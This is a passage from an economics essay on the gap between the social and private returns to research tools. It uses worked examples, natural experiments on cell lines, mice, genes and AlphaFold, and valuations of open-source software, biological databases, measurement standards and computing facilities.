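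Scientists evidently do not always wait for a company to supply what they need. But the same result suggests that manufacturers leave out improvements that matter more to science than to sales, which we would expect if the gap is large. Like Mansfield's sample, this one also excludes projects that nobody took up, including any useful tools that no single user had enough reason to develop.

Other researchers benefit only if the tool spreads. Von Hippel (2002), in *Open source projects as horizontal innovation networks*, listed three conditions under which users can manage without manufacturers. Some users must have enough reason to innovate, some must have a reason to reveal what they made, and users must be able to distribute it cheaply enough to compete with commercial suppliers. Software often meets all three because copying it costs almost nothing. An instrument usually needs a manufacturer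 once many laboratories want it, and the manufacturer then has to sell what scientists might otherwise have shared. *Scientific Instrument Making, Epistemology, and the Conflict between Gift and Commodity Economics* describes this tension between giving and selling as a weak point in the connection between science and technology.

A builder who gives a tool away gains only from using it, so the gap stays wide. But the gap does no harm, at least to the supply of the first version, because the builder needed the tool enough to make it anyway.

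### Ten laboratories and one tool

Suppose ten laboratories can all use the same tool at once. The tool costs 100 to build and would gain each laboratory 30, or 300 in total. No laboratory would build it for its own use alone, because it would lose 70. If the builder could charge the other nine 40 percent of their gain, it would receive 30 + 108 = 138 and would build the tool. The ratio of social to private benefit would fall from 10 to about 2.2. Charging 26 percent would be enough to cover the cost, so a tool with many users needs only moderate excludability to be profitable.

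Charging for the tool loses more of the benefit when users differ. Suppose the other nine laboratories gain 10, 15, 20 and so on up to 50, which still adds up to 270. If the builder has to charge them all the same price, it can earn almost 150 by setting that price just below 25. Three laboratories then go without the tool, and the total gain falls from 300 to 255. The builder receives about 180, so the ratio is only 1.4, but the gap is narrower partly because 45 of the benefit has been lost. Any wider benefit the tool would have brought through those three laboratories' research is also lost.

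The laboratories could instead contribute 10 each and keep a gain of 20. But if they cannot keep anyone from using the tool, each would do better to let the others pay. Four laboratories could cover the cost with 25 each and still gain 5, but the six that paid nothing would gain 30. An agreement that takes effect only if all ten sign would remove the incentive to hold out, because a laboratory that refused would get no tool. Ten laboratories that know each other may reach such an agreement, but thousands of scattered users probably will not.

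One large user can make an agreement unnecessary. If one laboratory gains 120 and the other nine gain 20 each, the total is still 300, and the large laboratory builds the tool without charging anyone. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg describe something similar in the early history of microelectronics. The US Defense Department wanted components far more advanced than any that existed and was willing to pay for them and bear some of the risk. The Bell telephone companies and IBM also contributed to fundamental advances because they needed the results. Later users of electronics benefited from the work of all three.

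The same problem can return with upkeep, even after someone has paid for the tool. Suppose a grant pays the 100 to build the tool, and ten laboratories each gain 3 a year from it for ten years, as long as someone spends 5 a year on maintenance. Together they gain 30 a year, but maintenance costs more than any one laboratory gains. Unless they share the cost, the tool becomes unusable soon after the grant ends.

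### Which tools should have a large gap?

Excludability should be the best single predictor, because it determines how the number of users affects the gap. If users pay, more users make a tool more profitable, but if they don't, each additional user raises only the social return. Whether anyone builds the tool anyway then depends on how much its largest user would gain, and whether it lasts depends on how much upkeep it needs.

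On this reasoning, the gap should be largest for something like a public dataset that thousands of researchers use a little and that needs constant correction. It should be much smaller for an expensive instrument that a few wealthy laboratories need badly and buy from its maker. Research tools as a class may therefore have no typical gap. We also can't estimate the gap for a particular tool from these features alone, because we would need to know what share of the tool's value its maker collects. Studies of restricted mice and gene data have at least measured how much access charges reduce research.

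A large gap also does not guarantee a high return on the next dollar. The table compares four ways of spending 100 on a tool for the ten laboratories. The last column shows how much benefit a grant of 100 would add compared with no grant.

| Use of the 100 | Builder's benefit | Total benefit | Ratio | Benefit added by a grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New tool, equal users, no charge | 30 | 300 | 10 | 300 |
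| New tool, builder charges 40 percent | 138 | 300 | 2.2 | 0 |
| New tool, one user gains 120, no charge | 120 | 300 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Improvement worth 5 to each laboratory, no charge | 5 | 50 | 10 | 50 |

Where the builder can charge, or where one laboratory needs the tool badly enough, somebody would have built it without the grant, so the grant only saves the builder money, even though outsiders still receive more than half of the benefit. The new tool without charges and the later improvement both have a ratio of 10, and nobody would pay for either privately. Spending 100 on the new tool would produce benefits worth 300, while spending it on the improvement would produce benefits worth 50.

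## What happened to research when tools became easier or harder to get?

Restrictions on a research tool waste part of its value only if they keep researchers from using it. Comparing popular tools with neglected ones can't show whether this happens, because a useful tool attracts both users and distributors. Economists have therefore looked for cases where access to a tool changed for reasons mostly unrelated to its usefulness.

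### Cell lines that moved to a public collection

Biologists often need the same living material that an earlier team used, such as a line of tumor cells that keeps growing in the laboratory. They can ask that team for a sample, but few laboratories have the equipment to verify the samples they send out. Walter Nelson-Rees and his collaborators showed that HeLa, an especially vigorous line, had contaminated dozens of cell lines widely used in the 1970s. This finding cast doubt on decades of cancer research.

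Furman and Stern (2011), in *Climbing atop the Shoulders of Giants*, studied the American Type Culture Collection (ATCC) in Virginia, a large collection that tests, stores and distributes biological materials. Important materials are more likely to end up at ATCC, so a simple comparison with materials held elsewhere would mix up the effect of the collection with the quality of what it holds. Furman and Stern avoided this problem by studying three smaller collections that each moved to ATCC as a whole. Two moved in the early 1980s because the institutes that kept them were short of money, and one moved in 1994 because the scientist in charge changed jobs. Researchers could obtain the materials before the move, and nobody held patents on them.

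Each material had an article that first described it. Furman and Stern matched 108 of these articles with 108 others on similar subjects, mostly from the same journal and year, and counted citations to both groups up to 2001. Suppose an article on a cell line receives 10 citations a year before the move and its match receives 5. Articles are cited less as they age, and some years later the match receives 4, a fall of 20 percent. Without the move, we would expect the first article's citations to fall by the same percentage, to 8. If it receives 13.4, the gain is 68 percent.

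The gain was 125 percent in the main estimate, and 68 percent once Furman and Stern allowed for the chance that articles about these materials might keep being cited for longer than others. It was 58 to 63 percent when they dropped the matched articles and relied only on differences in timing. Citations had shown no clear upward trend in the nine years before the move, which supports the assumption that its timing was unrelated to scientific interest.

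The gain grew from about 40 percent just after the move to more than 125 percent ten years later. This may be because researchers keep finding new uses for stored materials. *Thermus aquaticus*, a bacterium from the hot springs of Yellowstone, had no known practical use when it entered the collection. More than 15 years later, Kary Mullis used it to develop the polymerase chain reaction, the standard method of copying DNA. But these articles might also have stayed useful for longer without the move, and the data cannot separate the two explanations.

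Furman and Stern found that citations to the most closely related articles by the same authors also rose, by 75 percent, so scientists do not seem to have simply switched from citing those articles to citing the one in ATCC's catalog. The number of institutions citing an article for the first time rose by 98 percent, so the materials were reaching new users. Citations from articles that spanned several subjects more than doubled, while citations from single-subject articles fell by about 27 percent. Tested materials may matter more in complex projects, but that does not explain why citations from single-subject articles fell.

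ATCC charged an average of $223 for the materials in the sample, so the gain came from reliable supply, testing and a public catalog rather than free access. The evidence comes from only three moves, and 102 of the 108 articles concern the two from the early 1980s.

### What does an extra citation cost?

In their 2010 manuscript, Furman and Stern compared the cost per citation of depositing materials with that of funding new research. For new research they used $2,887 per citation, the lowest figure in a study by James Adams and Zvi Griliches, adjusted to 2002 prices. For a deposit they used $10,000, the top of the range in an OECD survey. They then applied the 67.7 percent citation gain to four kinds of articles. An article from a top-ten biology department, for example, receives 24.6 citations in its first five years. A deposit would add 16.7 more, at about $600 per citation.

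| Article whose material enters the collection | Extra citations | Cost per extra citation | Cost of a citation from new research, divided by this cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| From a biology department outside the top ten | 9.7 | $1,033 | 2.8 |
| From a top-ten biology department | 16.7 | $600 | 4.8 |
| Average of all 216 articles in the sample | 30.1 | $332 | 8.7 |
| Average of the 108 articles whose materials moved | 41.0 | $244 | 11.8 |

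So a dollar spent on deposits brings about 3 to 12 times as many citations as a dollar spent on new research. The manuscript gives a baseline of 60 citations for both of the last two rows, but 67.7 percent of 60 is 40.6, which matches only the last row. The third row's figure of 30.1 implies a baseline of about 44.5.

Furman and Stern chose their cost figures to favor new research, and they used one of their lower estimates of the gain. The gain in the years just after a move was even lower, about 40 percent. With that figure, the ratio in the first row falls from 2.8 to about 1.7, which still favors deposits over new research.

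However, the comparison leaves out the cost of creating the material. At $2,887 per citation, an article with 24.6 citations costs about $71,000. The article and deposit together cost $81,000 and bring 41.3 citations, or $1,964 each. That is about 1.5 times as many citations per dollar as research without a deposit, compared with 4.8 times for the deposit alone. The higher ratio applies to a funder deciding what to do with materials that already exist. It holds only while there are useful materials left to deposit, and a funder that paid only for deposits would soon run out of them.

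The calculation also leaves out the cost of the later studies that do the citing. At $71,000 each, the articles behind 16.7 extra citations would cost about $1.2 million. The omission affects both sides of the comparison, since studies that cite new research also need funding, but it means that neither cost per citation can be turned into a rate of return. Furman and Stern did not measure what the additional research was worth, and they describe the exercise as "back-of-the-envelope."

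### Engineered mice after the NIH agreements

In the 1990s, the chemical company DuPont controlled the use of two kinds of genetically engineered mice. The Oncomouse readily develops cancer. Aghion, Dewatripont and colleagues explain that Cre-lox mice let scientists switch genes on in specific types of cells. According to a summary by the American Economic Association, the NIH signed agreements with DuPont in 1998 and 1999 that removed a barrier to academic use of the mice.

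In *Of Mice and Academics*, Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2016) used the agreements as a natural experiment, comparing later research that built on the mice the agreements covered with research that built on other engineered mice. Research on the newly accessible mice increased, which they attribute to a wider variety of research paths. New researchers also entered the field. Williams (2013), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, a study of human genes, cites a 2008 version of the mouse paper that put the rise in citations at 20 to 40 percent.

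Murray and colleagues found that scientists did not create fewer new mice when access became easier, even though they or their universities stood to earn less from them. This supports open access, but the finding may not apply to companies, which, unlike academic scientists, create tools mainly to sell them.

The agreements changed who could supply the mice as well as the legal terms. Russo reported in *Technology Transfer Pact Could Be A Model for Future Agreements* that a separate deal allowed the Jackson Laboratory, a nonprofit repository in Maine, to breed Cre-lox mice and distribute them to universities and companies. Part of the increase may therefore have come from better supply, as it did with the cell lines.

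### Genes that one company held for up to two years

Williams studied a restriction that ended on a predictable date. The Human Genome Project, a public effort that began in 1990, required its laboratories to post each gene sequence online within 24 hours. Celera, a private company, started sequencing in 1999 and released an incomplete draft of the genome in 2001. The public project had not yet sequenced some of the genes in that draft, but everyone knew it would by 2003.

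Until then, Williams explains, Celera protected those genes by contract. Anyone could view the data after agreeing not to redistribute or commercialize them, and academics could use them in published research. Companies needed a license to sell a product based on a gene. Celera also sold fuller access to its database. Drug companies paid $5 million to $15 million a year, and universities and research institutes paid $7,500 to $15,000 per laboratory. In Hirshleifer's terms, the buyers were paying for foreknowledge, since the same sequences would soon be free. But an early gene sequence can lead to an earlier medical test, unlike the news about the corn harvest.

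Celera held 1,682 of the 27,882 known genes in this way. By 2009, scientists had published an average of 1.2 papers on each of them, compared with 2.1 on each of the other genes first sequenced in 2001. Laboratories offered diagnostic tests based on 3 percent of Celera's genes and 5.4 percent of the others.

Some of that difference was there from the start. The public project had deliberately gone after genes with known medical importance, so the genes left to Celera were less promising on average. Williams dealt with this in three ways:

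- She allowed for the number of papers on each gene before 2001. Celera's genes still had 20 to 30 percent less later research and product development.
- She followed each gene over time. Yearly publications rose when a gene became public and stayed higher. If scientists had merely been waiting for the free data, there should have been a burst of papers followed by a decline.
- She compared the 1,047 Celera genes that became public in 2002 with the 635 that became public in 2003. Earlier papers did not predict which group a gene would be in, so this is the cleanest comparison.

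In the last comparison, scientists soon published as many papers a year on one group as on the other. But the genes that became public in 2003 were still less likely to have a known link to a disease or other trait. The data fit a simple account in which scientists lost a year of research to the extra year of protection and never made it up. That is the same kind of loss as in Jones and Summers's thought experiment about a one-year pause, but limited to a few hundred genes.

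In the earlier license example, the drug company lost money if it negotiated only after investing. Williams found that Celera usually negotiated licenses after the investment. She also cites a study of chemical and pharmaceutical companies in which only 23 percent of licensing agreements came before the investment.

None of this shows that society would have been better off without Celera. The public project moved its target completion date from 2005 to 2003 after Celera announced its plans, and many observers credit the competition. Celera held 1,047 genes for about one year and 635 for about two, which adds up to some 2,300 gene-years of restricted access. Sequencing all 27,882 genes a month earlier would have added about as many gene-years of free access. Nobody knows how much time the competition saved, but by this rough calculation, about a month would have been enough to offset the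 restrictions.

Williams therefore limits her conclusion to what should have happened after Celera entered. A government or foundation could have paid the company a lump sum to release the data, which would have rewarded it without restricting research.

### Gene patents

A few years later, Williams and Bhaven Sampat asked whether patents on human genes had a similar effect, and found that they had "no quantitatively important effect" on later research or product development (*How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?*, 2019).

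American patent applications must list the exact DNA sequences they claim, so Sampat and Williams could match applications to genes. They counted scientific papers, clinical trials and diagnostic tests for each gene. Patented genes had attracted more research and investment than other genes even before anyone patented them, so comparing the two groups would hide any harm that patents do.

Sampat and Williams instead compared genes in successful applications with genes in unsuccessful ones. Both groups had received similar attention before the applications, and the later differences between them were small and fairly precisely estimated. As a second test, they used differences in leniency between patent examiners, as Dyèvre later did. This works because the patent office assigns examiners more or less at random within a field and year. Their estimates from this test were less precise but pointed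 to the same conclusion.

In 2013, the US Supreme Court struck down some of the patents that the company Myriad Genetics held on genes linked to breast and ovarian cancer, partly on the ground that such patents would inhibit future innovation. Sampat and Williams found no support for that argument for genes. Apart from any effect on innovation, patients may have paid higher prices for tests.

Patents may do more harm in other fields. Sampat and Williams cite work by Alberto Galasso and Mark Schankerman, who used the random assignment of judges to court cases to study the effects of canceling a patent. Later patents cited the canceled patent 50 percent more often on average, but citations did not rise in the field that includes most gene patents. Citations are a loose measure, since an inventor can cite a patent without needing a license to it.

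### Why did contracts matter more than patents?

Sampat and Williams conclude that Celera's contracts held back research on the genome but gene patents did not, even though both gave an owner a claim on products that others might develop.

One likely reason is that a patent application makes the sequence public. A scientist can read it and start work without contacting the owner, and very few owners of human gene patents have gone to court to enforce them. A scientist who wanted Celera's data had to accept the company's terms first. Celera was also applying for patents on its genes, so worries about those patents could have caused some of the effect Williams measured. But the contracts are the more likely cause, because research picked up when the public project released the sequences, which let scientists use them without accepting Celera's terms while the patent applications remained unsettled.

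The studies also use different comparisons. Williams compared protected genes with genes that were free to everyone, while Sampat and Williams compared patented genes with genes whose patent applications had failed. If the mere possibility of a patent deters researchers, it could have reduced research on both groups in the second study, and comparing them would not reveal that effect.

Tools also differ in whether the user needs something from the owner besides permission. A gene sequence can be copied from a document, but a cell line or a mouse has to come from a laboratory that keeps it. Furman and Stern, citing surveys by Eric Campbell and colleagues and by John Walsh and colleagues, write that discoverers may be reluctant to supply materials to people whose experiments could undermine their results. A public collection lets researchers get the materials without the discoverer's agreement.

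| Tool | What changed | Later research |
|---|---|---|
| Cell lines (Furman and Stern) | A public collection tested and distributed them. No patents were involved. | 58% to 125% more citations |
| Engineered mice (Murray and colleagues) | Academic users got easier legal terms, and a repository could distribute some of the mice. | 20% to 40% more citations |
| Human genes (Williams) | A company restricted use by contract for up to two years. | 20% to 30% less research and product development |
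| Human genes (Sampat and Williams) | The patent office granted or refused a patent on a published sequence. | No important difference |

The third row's fall of 20 to 30 percent under protection is equivalent to a rise of 25 to 43 percent without it, which can be compared with the first two rows. On this scale, the mouse agreements and Celera's contracts had effects of about the same size. The effect was largest in the case where no legal rights changed and smallest in the case where only legal rights changed. Four cases from biology with differing measures cannot establish a rule, but they suggest that whether researchers can get a working copy matters at least as much as who owns the rights.

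This complicates the idea of narrowing the gap between social and private returns by giving toolmakers stronger rights. For genes, patents could have raised the private return with little loss of later research, whereas contracts raised it but noticeably reduced later research. Sampat and Williams point out that companies that cannot get patents will look for other protection. A ban on patents could therefore reduce access if companies turn to contracts or secrecy.

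### A free database of protein structures

In the cases so far, access to an existing tool changed. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, studied a new tool that was free from the start. A protein's three-dimensional shape helps explain what it does and how a drug might act on it. Determining one shape by experiment can take months or years and cost $100,000 or more. In July 2021, Google DeepMind released AlphaFold2, a program that predicts the shape from the protein's chemical sequence, along with a free database of about 365,000 predictions. A year later, the database covered more than 200 million proteins.

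Researchers learned little from a prediction if somebody had already determined the protein's shape by experiment. Hill and Stein therefore used these solved proteins, about 8 percent of their sample, as the comparison group. They counted papers on each of 546,646 proteins from 2017 to 2024, excluding papers that reported structures. After the release, research on unsolved proteins rose by 16 to 25 percent relative to solved ones, and by 35 to 40 percent in the final year. If proteins very similar to a solved one also count as solved, the increase is 7 to 17 percent.

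To check whether some other development in 2021 might have drawn attention to neglected proteins, Hill and Stein looked at which papers cited AlphaFold. About 2 percent of all protein papers cited it in 2024, but the rate was about 50 percent higher for papers on previously unsolved proteins. That makes AlphaFold a plausible cause, though many users may not have cited it.

The increase is relative, so it does not show how much research AlphaFold added. Suppose scientists publish 10 papers on solved proteins and 10 on unsolved ones, then switch one paper to the unsolved group. The counts become 9 and 11, a 22 percent relative gain for unsolved proteins, but the total is still 20. The real totals for the two groups were also roughly equal before the release, because solved proteins had 9 to 18 times as many papers each but there were far fewer of them. A shift of about one paper in twenty could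 therefore produce the whole estimate.

The same doubt applies to the earlier studies. Scientists who avoided Celera's genes may have worked on other genes, and those who took up a cell line from ATCC may have dropped another project. Such a shift still has some value if people move to questions they consider more promising, but counting papers overstates that value. Furman and Stern's check on related articles rules out only switching between close substitutes.

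Scientists deposited experimental structures at the same rate after AlphaFold's release as before, even though its predictions might have made some experiments unnecessary. They used the predictions to speed up their work. The most common experimental method needs a similar known structure as a starting point. For proteins with no such structure, more than half of the new structures solved by this method used an AlphaFold prediction by early 2024, compared with about 10 percent for other proteins. Structural biologists may also have kept doing experiments because they are trained to do them, so the steady output does not prove that every experiment was still worth doing.

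Free access may matter most to people who had the least access before. Divakaruni, Bares and Phalippou (2025), in *AI-qualizing Science*, found that AlphaFold benefited researchers at lower-ranked universities. Similarly, new institutions joined the research after the cell lines moved, and new researchers joined after the mouse agreements.

Hill and Stein found no sign that the predictions had led to more early drug research. They counted published experiments that test whether a chemical binds to a protein, and saw no relative increase for the previously unsolved proteins in the three years after the release. The estimate is imprecise, and drug companies keep many of their experiments private. Hill and Stein suggest that knowing a protein's shape is not enough to start looking for a drug, because researchers also need to know what the protein does and whether it is involved in a disease.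 Papers on those subjects have increased, so drug research may follow.

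## What are free software, databases and measurement standards worth?

Counts of papers and citations can show that researchers do more work when a tool is easy to get, but they don't measure what that work is worth. Buyers value a product at its price or more, so the price is a starting point for estimating its worth. Free tools have no price, so economists estimate their value from costs, surveys and time.

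### Four values for the same program

Suppose 50 laboratories use a free program that cost 100 to write and will be useful for one year. Without it, 40 of them would each spend extra staff time worth 30 doing the calculations by hand. The other 10 have more calculations, so each would spend extra time worth 150. The laboratories say, when asked, that they would pay an average of 10 for the program, because their software budgets are small.

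| Method | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of writing the program once | 100 | 100 |
| What users say they would pay | 50 × 10 | 500 |
| Time saved | 40 × 30 + 10 × 150 | 2,700 |
| Cost if every user wrote its own | 50 × 100 | 5,000 |

The highest value is 50 times the lowest, and none of the four equals what the laboratories would lose if the program disappeared. Ten laboratories would each write their own for 100 rather than lose 150, and the other 40 would each accept a loss of 30, for a total loss of 2,200. If one laboratory rewrote the program and shared it, the total loss would be only 100, plus any loss from delay. The value of a free tool therefore depends on what its users would do without it, which economists call the counterfactual.

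### If every firm wrote its own software

The largest published valuation of a free tool is of open-source software, which anyone may copy, use and change. *The Value of Open Source Software* (Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou, 2024) values the most widely used open-source software at $4.15 billion on the "supply side" and $8.8 trillion on the "demand side," according to its abstract, quoted in Willison (2025). The first figure is the cost of developing the programs, and the second is what companies would spend if each had to develop all its open-source programs itself, according to Heise's *Harvard study*. Tidelift's *Eight trillion dollars* reports that the researchers estimated the costs from the size of the code and identified the programs in use from data collected from websites.

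The second figure is about 2,100 times the first. Both are costs, so this ratio does not measure the benefit of each dollar spent on open-source software. If a given program would cost every firm the same amount to write, the ratio is the average number of firms that use each program, weighted by the program's cost. In the example above, the ratio is 50, the number of laboratories, and it would still be 50 if the program saved each laboratory only a minute.

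The $8.8 trillion is better understood as an upper limit on what firms would lose. Apart from losses caused by delays, a firm never loses more than the cost of writing a substitute, and it loses less if it can buy one or manage without. Hoffmann, Nagle and Zhou estimate that firms would have to spend 3.5 times more on software than they do now. Many firms would surely use less software instead, and software companies would write popular programs once and sell them to everyone. If all firms cooperated perfectly, replacing the software would cost them $4.15 billion plus whatever they lost while waiting for it.

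*The supply and demand side economic value of open source software* (2024), a summary of the paper, puts the demand-side value at $2.6 trillion to $13.2 trillion and reports that about 3,000 programmers, or 5 percent of the total, produced 96 percent of it. That implies about 60,000 programmers in all, so the total must include only people who wrote the software in the study. The top 3,000 account for about $2.8 billion each and the others for about $6 million each. A funder that paid for one more programmer could not expect to gain the average value across the two groups unless it knew in advance which programs would become popular.

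Most of this software is not a research tool. Professional, scientific and technical services have the highest demand-side value of any industry, but retail trade comes second and administrative services third.

### Asking the users of biological databases

The European Bioinformatics Institute (EMBL-EBI), near Cambridge, England, runs free databases of genes, proteins and other biological data, many of them with partners abroad. It has commissioned three valuations of these databases. The consultant Neil Beagrie and the economist John Houghton carried out the first two, *The Value and Impact of the European Bioinformatics Institute* (2016) and *Data-driven discovery* (2021). Frontier Economics carried out the third, *Open data* (2026).

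| Yearly value by method | 2016 | 2021 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What users say they would pay | £322 million | £1.25 billion | £1.7 billion |
| Time users spend with the databases | £2.3 billion | £5.5 billion | £5.8 billion |
| Time the databases save | £1–5 billion | £2.6–11 billion | £11.8 billion |
| Returns on the research they support | £0.9 billion | £2.2 billion | £6.3 billion |

The 2021 valuation put the yearly cost of the databases at £110 million, including spending by partners. Their value was therefore 11 times their cost when measured by what users would pay, and up to 102 times when measured by time saved. The range for time saved is wide because Beagrie and Houghton applied the saving first to the hours users spent with the data and then to all their working hours.

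All these totals come from user surveys. In 2021, Beagrie and Houghton received 4,920 usable answers, from about 1 percent of the estimated 450,000 to 500,000 users. Frontier Economics received just over 2,500, from about 0.5 percent of 520,000. People who rely on the databases every day are probably more likely to answer than people who look something up once a year. Respondents save an average of 11 hours a week. If only half of all users saved that much and the other half saved one hour, the £11.8 billion would fall to £6.4 billion.

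The invitations also gave people a reason to answer generously. The 2015 invitation, which Juan A. V. (2015) forwarded to a mailing list, said the study would help show funding bodies the benefits of free services. For the next survey, Beagrie's *Impact Survey for the European Bioinformatics Institute* invited anyone who had ever saved 15 minutes by using the data to "return the favour."

For the 2016 study, Beagrie and Houghton estimated the number of users from the 10.8 million computer addresses in the institute's logs. They divided by 7 because such logs overcount people, multiplied by about 1.16 because several people may share an address, and divided by 9 because the average respondent used nine services. This gave about 198,000 users. If the logs overcounted people by a factor of 3.5 instead of 7, the number of users and every total would double.

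The survey also asked users how much money they would accept to go without the databases for a year, which in principle is another measure of what the databases are worth to them. The average answer was £125,000 in 2016 (EMBL-EBI, 2016) and £68,600 in 2021. But the total that users said they would pay in 2021 comes to only about £2,600 each, roughly a twenty-sixth of that year's average. Budgets limit what people offer to pay, as many respondents told Frontier Economics, but nothing limits what they ask for in a hypothetical sale. The amount users say they would pay is therefore the more cautious figure, though it partly measures how much money they have.

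Valuing the time people spend with the databases has a different problem. Frontier Economics reasons that users must get at least as much out of this time as it is worth, or they would do something else. That is a fair minimum for the total benefit, but it doesn't subtract the time users give up. A scientist who spends ten hours on a search and gets a result worth exactly ten hours has gained nothing. The method can also count an improvement as a loss, because a faster search takes less time. In 2025 prices, the value of time spent fell from £6.7 billion in 2021 to £5.8 billion in 2026, while the value of time saved rose by 44 percent. Frontier Economics lists quicker access as one possible reason for the fall, along with a real decline in the databases' value.

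The last row of the table comes closest to a social return, since it covers what society gains from the research. But a survey of users cannot measure the return on research, so the calculation needs an assumed rate. The result also depends on the method, and Frontier Economics restated the 2021 figure of £2.2 billion as £4.9 billion. Adjusting for inflation raised the 2021 estimate of what users would pay by only about 20 percent, so most of the increase in the research figure must come from the new method.

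The databases are probably worth much more than they cost, because even the cautious estimate of their value is 11 times their cost. Their value would fall below their cost only if the average user valued them at less than about £230 a year. The estimates also leave out people who use the data through other databases or programs. More than a third of Frontier Economics' respondents maintain such secondary resources, some with hundreds or thousands of users.

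### Measurement standards

Gregory Tassey, an economist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), used the word "infratechnologies" for the measurement methods, reference data and technical interfaces that whole industries depend on. Tassey (2005) explains in *Underinvestment in Public Good Technologies* that companies use them in research, in production and in trade with each other. A buyer and a seller who measure a product in the same way, for example, have less to argue about. Everyone therefore gains when more companies adopt a standard, so it makes sense to let them use it for free. But Tassey points out that this "guarantees underinvestment" in the technical work behind it. The private return may never reach the minimum that companies demand, in which case the government has to pay for most of the work.

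NIST does much of this work in the United States, and since 1992 it has regularly commissioned studies of the benefits. NIST (2009) lists 16 of these studies, which it or its contractors completed between 2000 and 2010. The average benefit-cost ratio is 47, but the median is only 8.5. Five projects with ratios above 100 raise the average, and the other 11 average 7.5. NIST acknowledges that it picked projects that seemed to have affected industry, rather than choosing them at random. The list therefore has the same bias toward successes as many case studies of single innovations, and neither 47 nor 8.5 is a reliable estimate for NIST's work as a whole.

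The meaning of a benefit-cost ratio depends on what industry would have done without NIST. Link and Scott (2012), in *The Theory and Practice of Public-Sector R&D Economic Impact Analysis*, reviewed 17 of NIST's studies and explained that the benefits are mainly the costs industry avoided because NIST did the work. Suppose NIST spends 10 on a reference sample, and without it 20 companies would each have spent 25 on their own. The avoided cost is 500 and the ratio is 50. If the companies would have shared one sample costing 15, the ratio is 1.5. In both cases, a ratio above 1 shows that NIST did the work for less than industry would have spent, but it doesn't measure how much the sample was worth.

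In most of the studies, companies would have found only a partial substitute, so the benefits should also include what they would have lost by using something worse. Where companies would not have tried to replace NIST's work, the method is the same one Griliches used for hybrid corn. Link and Scott note that his estimate also depends on what would have happened without the public research. If seed companies would have developed hybrid corn without the government, the benefit of that research was only the money it saved them, not the full value of the corn.

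The best-known of NIST's high ratios is for its sulfur standards, which are fuel samples with a certified sulfur content that laboratories use to check their instruments. According to NIST, the samples saved $113 for every dollar spent and brought a net benefit of more than $409 million from 1984 to 2000. *Economic impact of standard reference materials for sulfur in fossil fuels* (Martin, Gallager and O'Connor, 2000) estimates the gains from better products, more efficient production, cheaper transactions and cleaner air. It describes the effect on research but does not value it, so the ratio of 113 is little help in judging the standards' value as research tools.

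In three of the studies that Link and Scott reviewed, by contrast, the estimated benefits came only from research and development. Two concerned methods and measurements for making semiconductors, and the third, ways of testing many combinations of materials at once. Their benefit-cost ratios were 6, 9 and 9, close to the median for the whole list. These ratios don't suggest that the savings in research are especially large, though three studies are too few to establish a typical value, and these left out the later gains to buyers of the improved products.

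The estimates are also less precise than they look. Link and Scott found that every study had too few respondents to report a statistical margin of error. For a 2001 study of computer access control, NIST's slides on the Farm Foundation's website give a benefit-cost ratio of 43 to 99, while NIST's list gives 109. As with agricultural research, yearly returns and benefit-cost ratios can rank projects differently. The study of refrigerant data reported a return of 433 percent a year and a ratio of 4, while the study of radioactive drugs reported 138 percent and a ratio of 97. NIST (2000) and Link and Scott both warned against comparing the results of different studies.

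### Supercomputers and particle accelerators

The replacement cost of a computing facility is easier to find because companies sell similar services. From 2011 to 2022, the US National Science Foundation (NSF) funded XSEDE, a project that gave academic researchers access to supercomputers and expert help. Snapp-Childs, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the value of advanced computing infrastructure for supporting research*, report that buying the same services commercially would have cost the NSF two to three times as much.

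Snapp-Childs and colleagues, who declare NSF funding, call this ratio a proxy for a return on investment. It shows whether the NSF should run such a service or buy it, but not whether the service was worth having, because researchers who got computing time for free might not have paid the market price for all of it. On the other hand, the ratio leaves out most of the value of any discoveries they made.

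Supporters of a facility sometimes quote a much larger figure, the total grant funding of the research projects that used it, but grants are a cost of research, not a benefit. XSEDE, for example, cost $200 million over its last six years and supported projects with $4.5 billion in grants, 22 times as much. Snapp-Childs and colleagues also warn that if a discovery depended on two facilities, counting its full value as a return on each would count it twice.

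A full cost-benefit analysis tries to add up everything that a facility brings to society. Florio, Forte and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring cost-benefit analysis of research, development and innovation infrastructures*, developed a method for this and applied it to the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at the European physics laboratory CERN, and to an Italian center that treats cancer with particle beams. Their calculation has the form:

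net benefit = use benefits + non-use benefits − costs

Use benefits go to the scientists and students who work at the facility, and to companies, patients and visitors. A company that builds magnets for an accelerator may learn skills that help it win other customers. The analysts count only the profit beyond what the company would have earned anyway. Wages are a cost, even though politicians often present jobs as a benefit. The non-use benefit is what taxpayers would pay for discovery itself, whether or not it ever proves useful. The analysts have to estimate this from a survey, as with the databases.

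Many of these amounts are uncertain, so Florio and colleagues use a computer to draw a value for each uncertain amount from a plausible range and calculate the net benefit. Repeating this many times gives a probability that the facility is worth its cost, which is more informative than a single ratio.

The method deliberately leaves out what nobody can measure, including unforeseeable practical uses of a discovery. Those uses may make up much of a research tool's social return.

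### Total value and the next dollar

Seventy-one percent of Frontier Economics' respondents said that without the databases their work would be impossible or would take much more time and effort. That answer concerns losing about 30 databases at once, so it is useful to a government considering closing the institute or letting its data go out of date. But funders more often have to decide whether to pay for one more database or a faster search, and they can't work out what either would add from the value of the existing databases.

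Comparing the valuations over time does not solve the problem. From 2016 to 2021, the reported annual cost rose by £63 million and the amount users said they would pay rose by £928 million, which suggests about £15 of benefit for each extra pound. But the later cost includes partners' spending, and the estimated number of users more than doubled, which may be because biologists needed more data for reasons unrelated to the institute's budget.

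What users lose when a tool is missing or inadequate is a better guide to the value of spending another dollar. Tassey reports several NIST studies that estimate such losses. One estimated that American carmakers and their suppliers lost about $1 billion a year because they could not easily exchange design data. Another estimated that inadequate software testing cost $1.8 billion a year in transport equipment and $3.3 billion in financial services, then extrapolated from these industries to $59.5 billion for the whole country.

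These figures measure the size of a problem. To estimate the return on the next dollar spent on it, we would also need to know how much of the loss a better tool would prevent and what the tool would cost. Better testing tools that cost $1 billion a year and prevented 10 percent of the $59.5 billion loss would return about $6 per dollar. If they prevented only 1 percent, they would cost more than they saved. NIST also chose the topics partly by consulting industry, in a process that Tassey calls "somewhat unstructured," so the topics probably include some of the most serious problems.

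### Do tools return more than other research?

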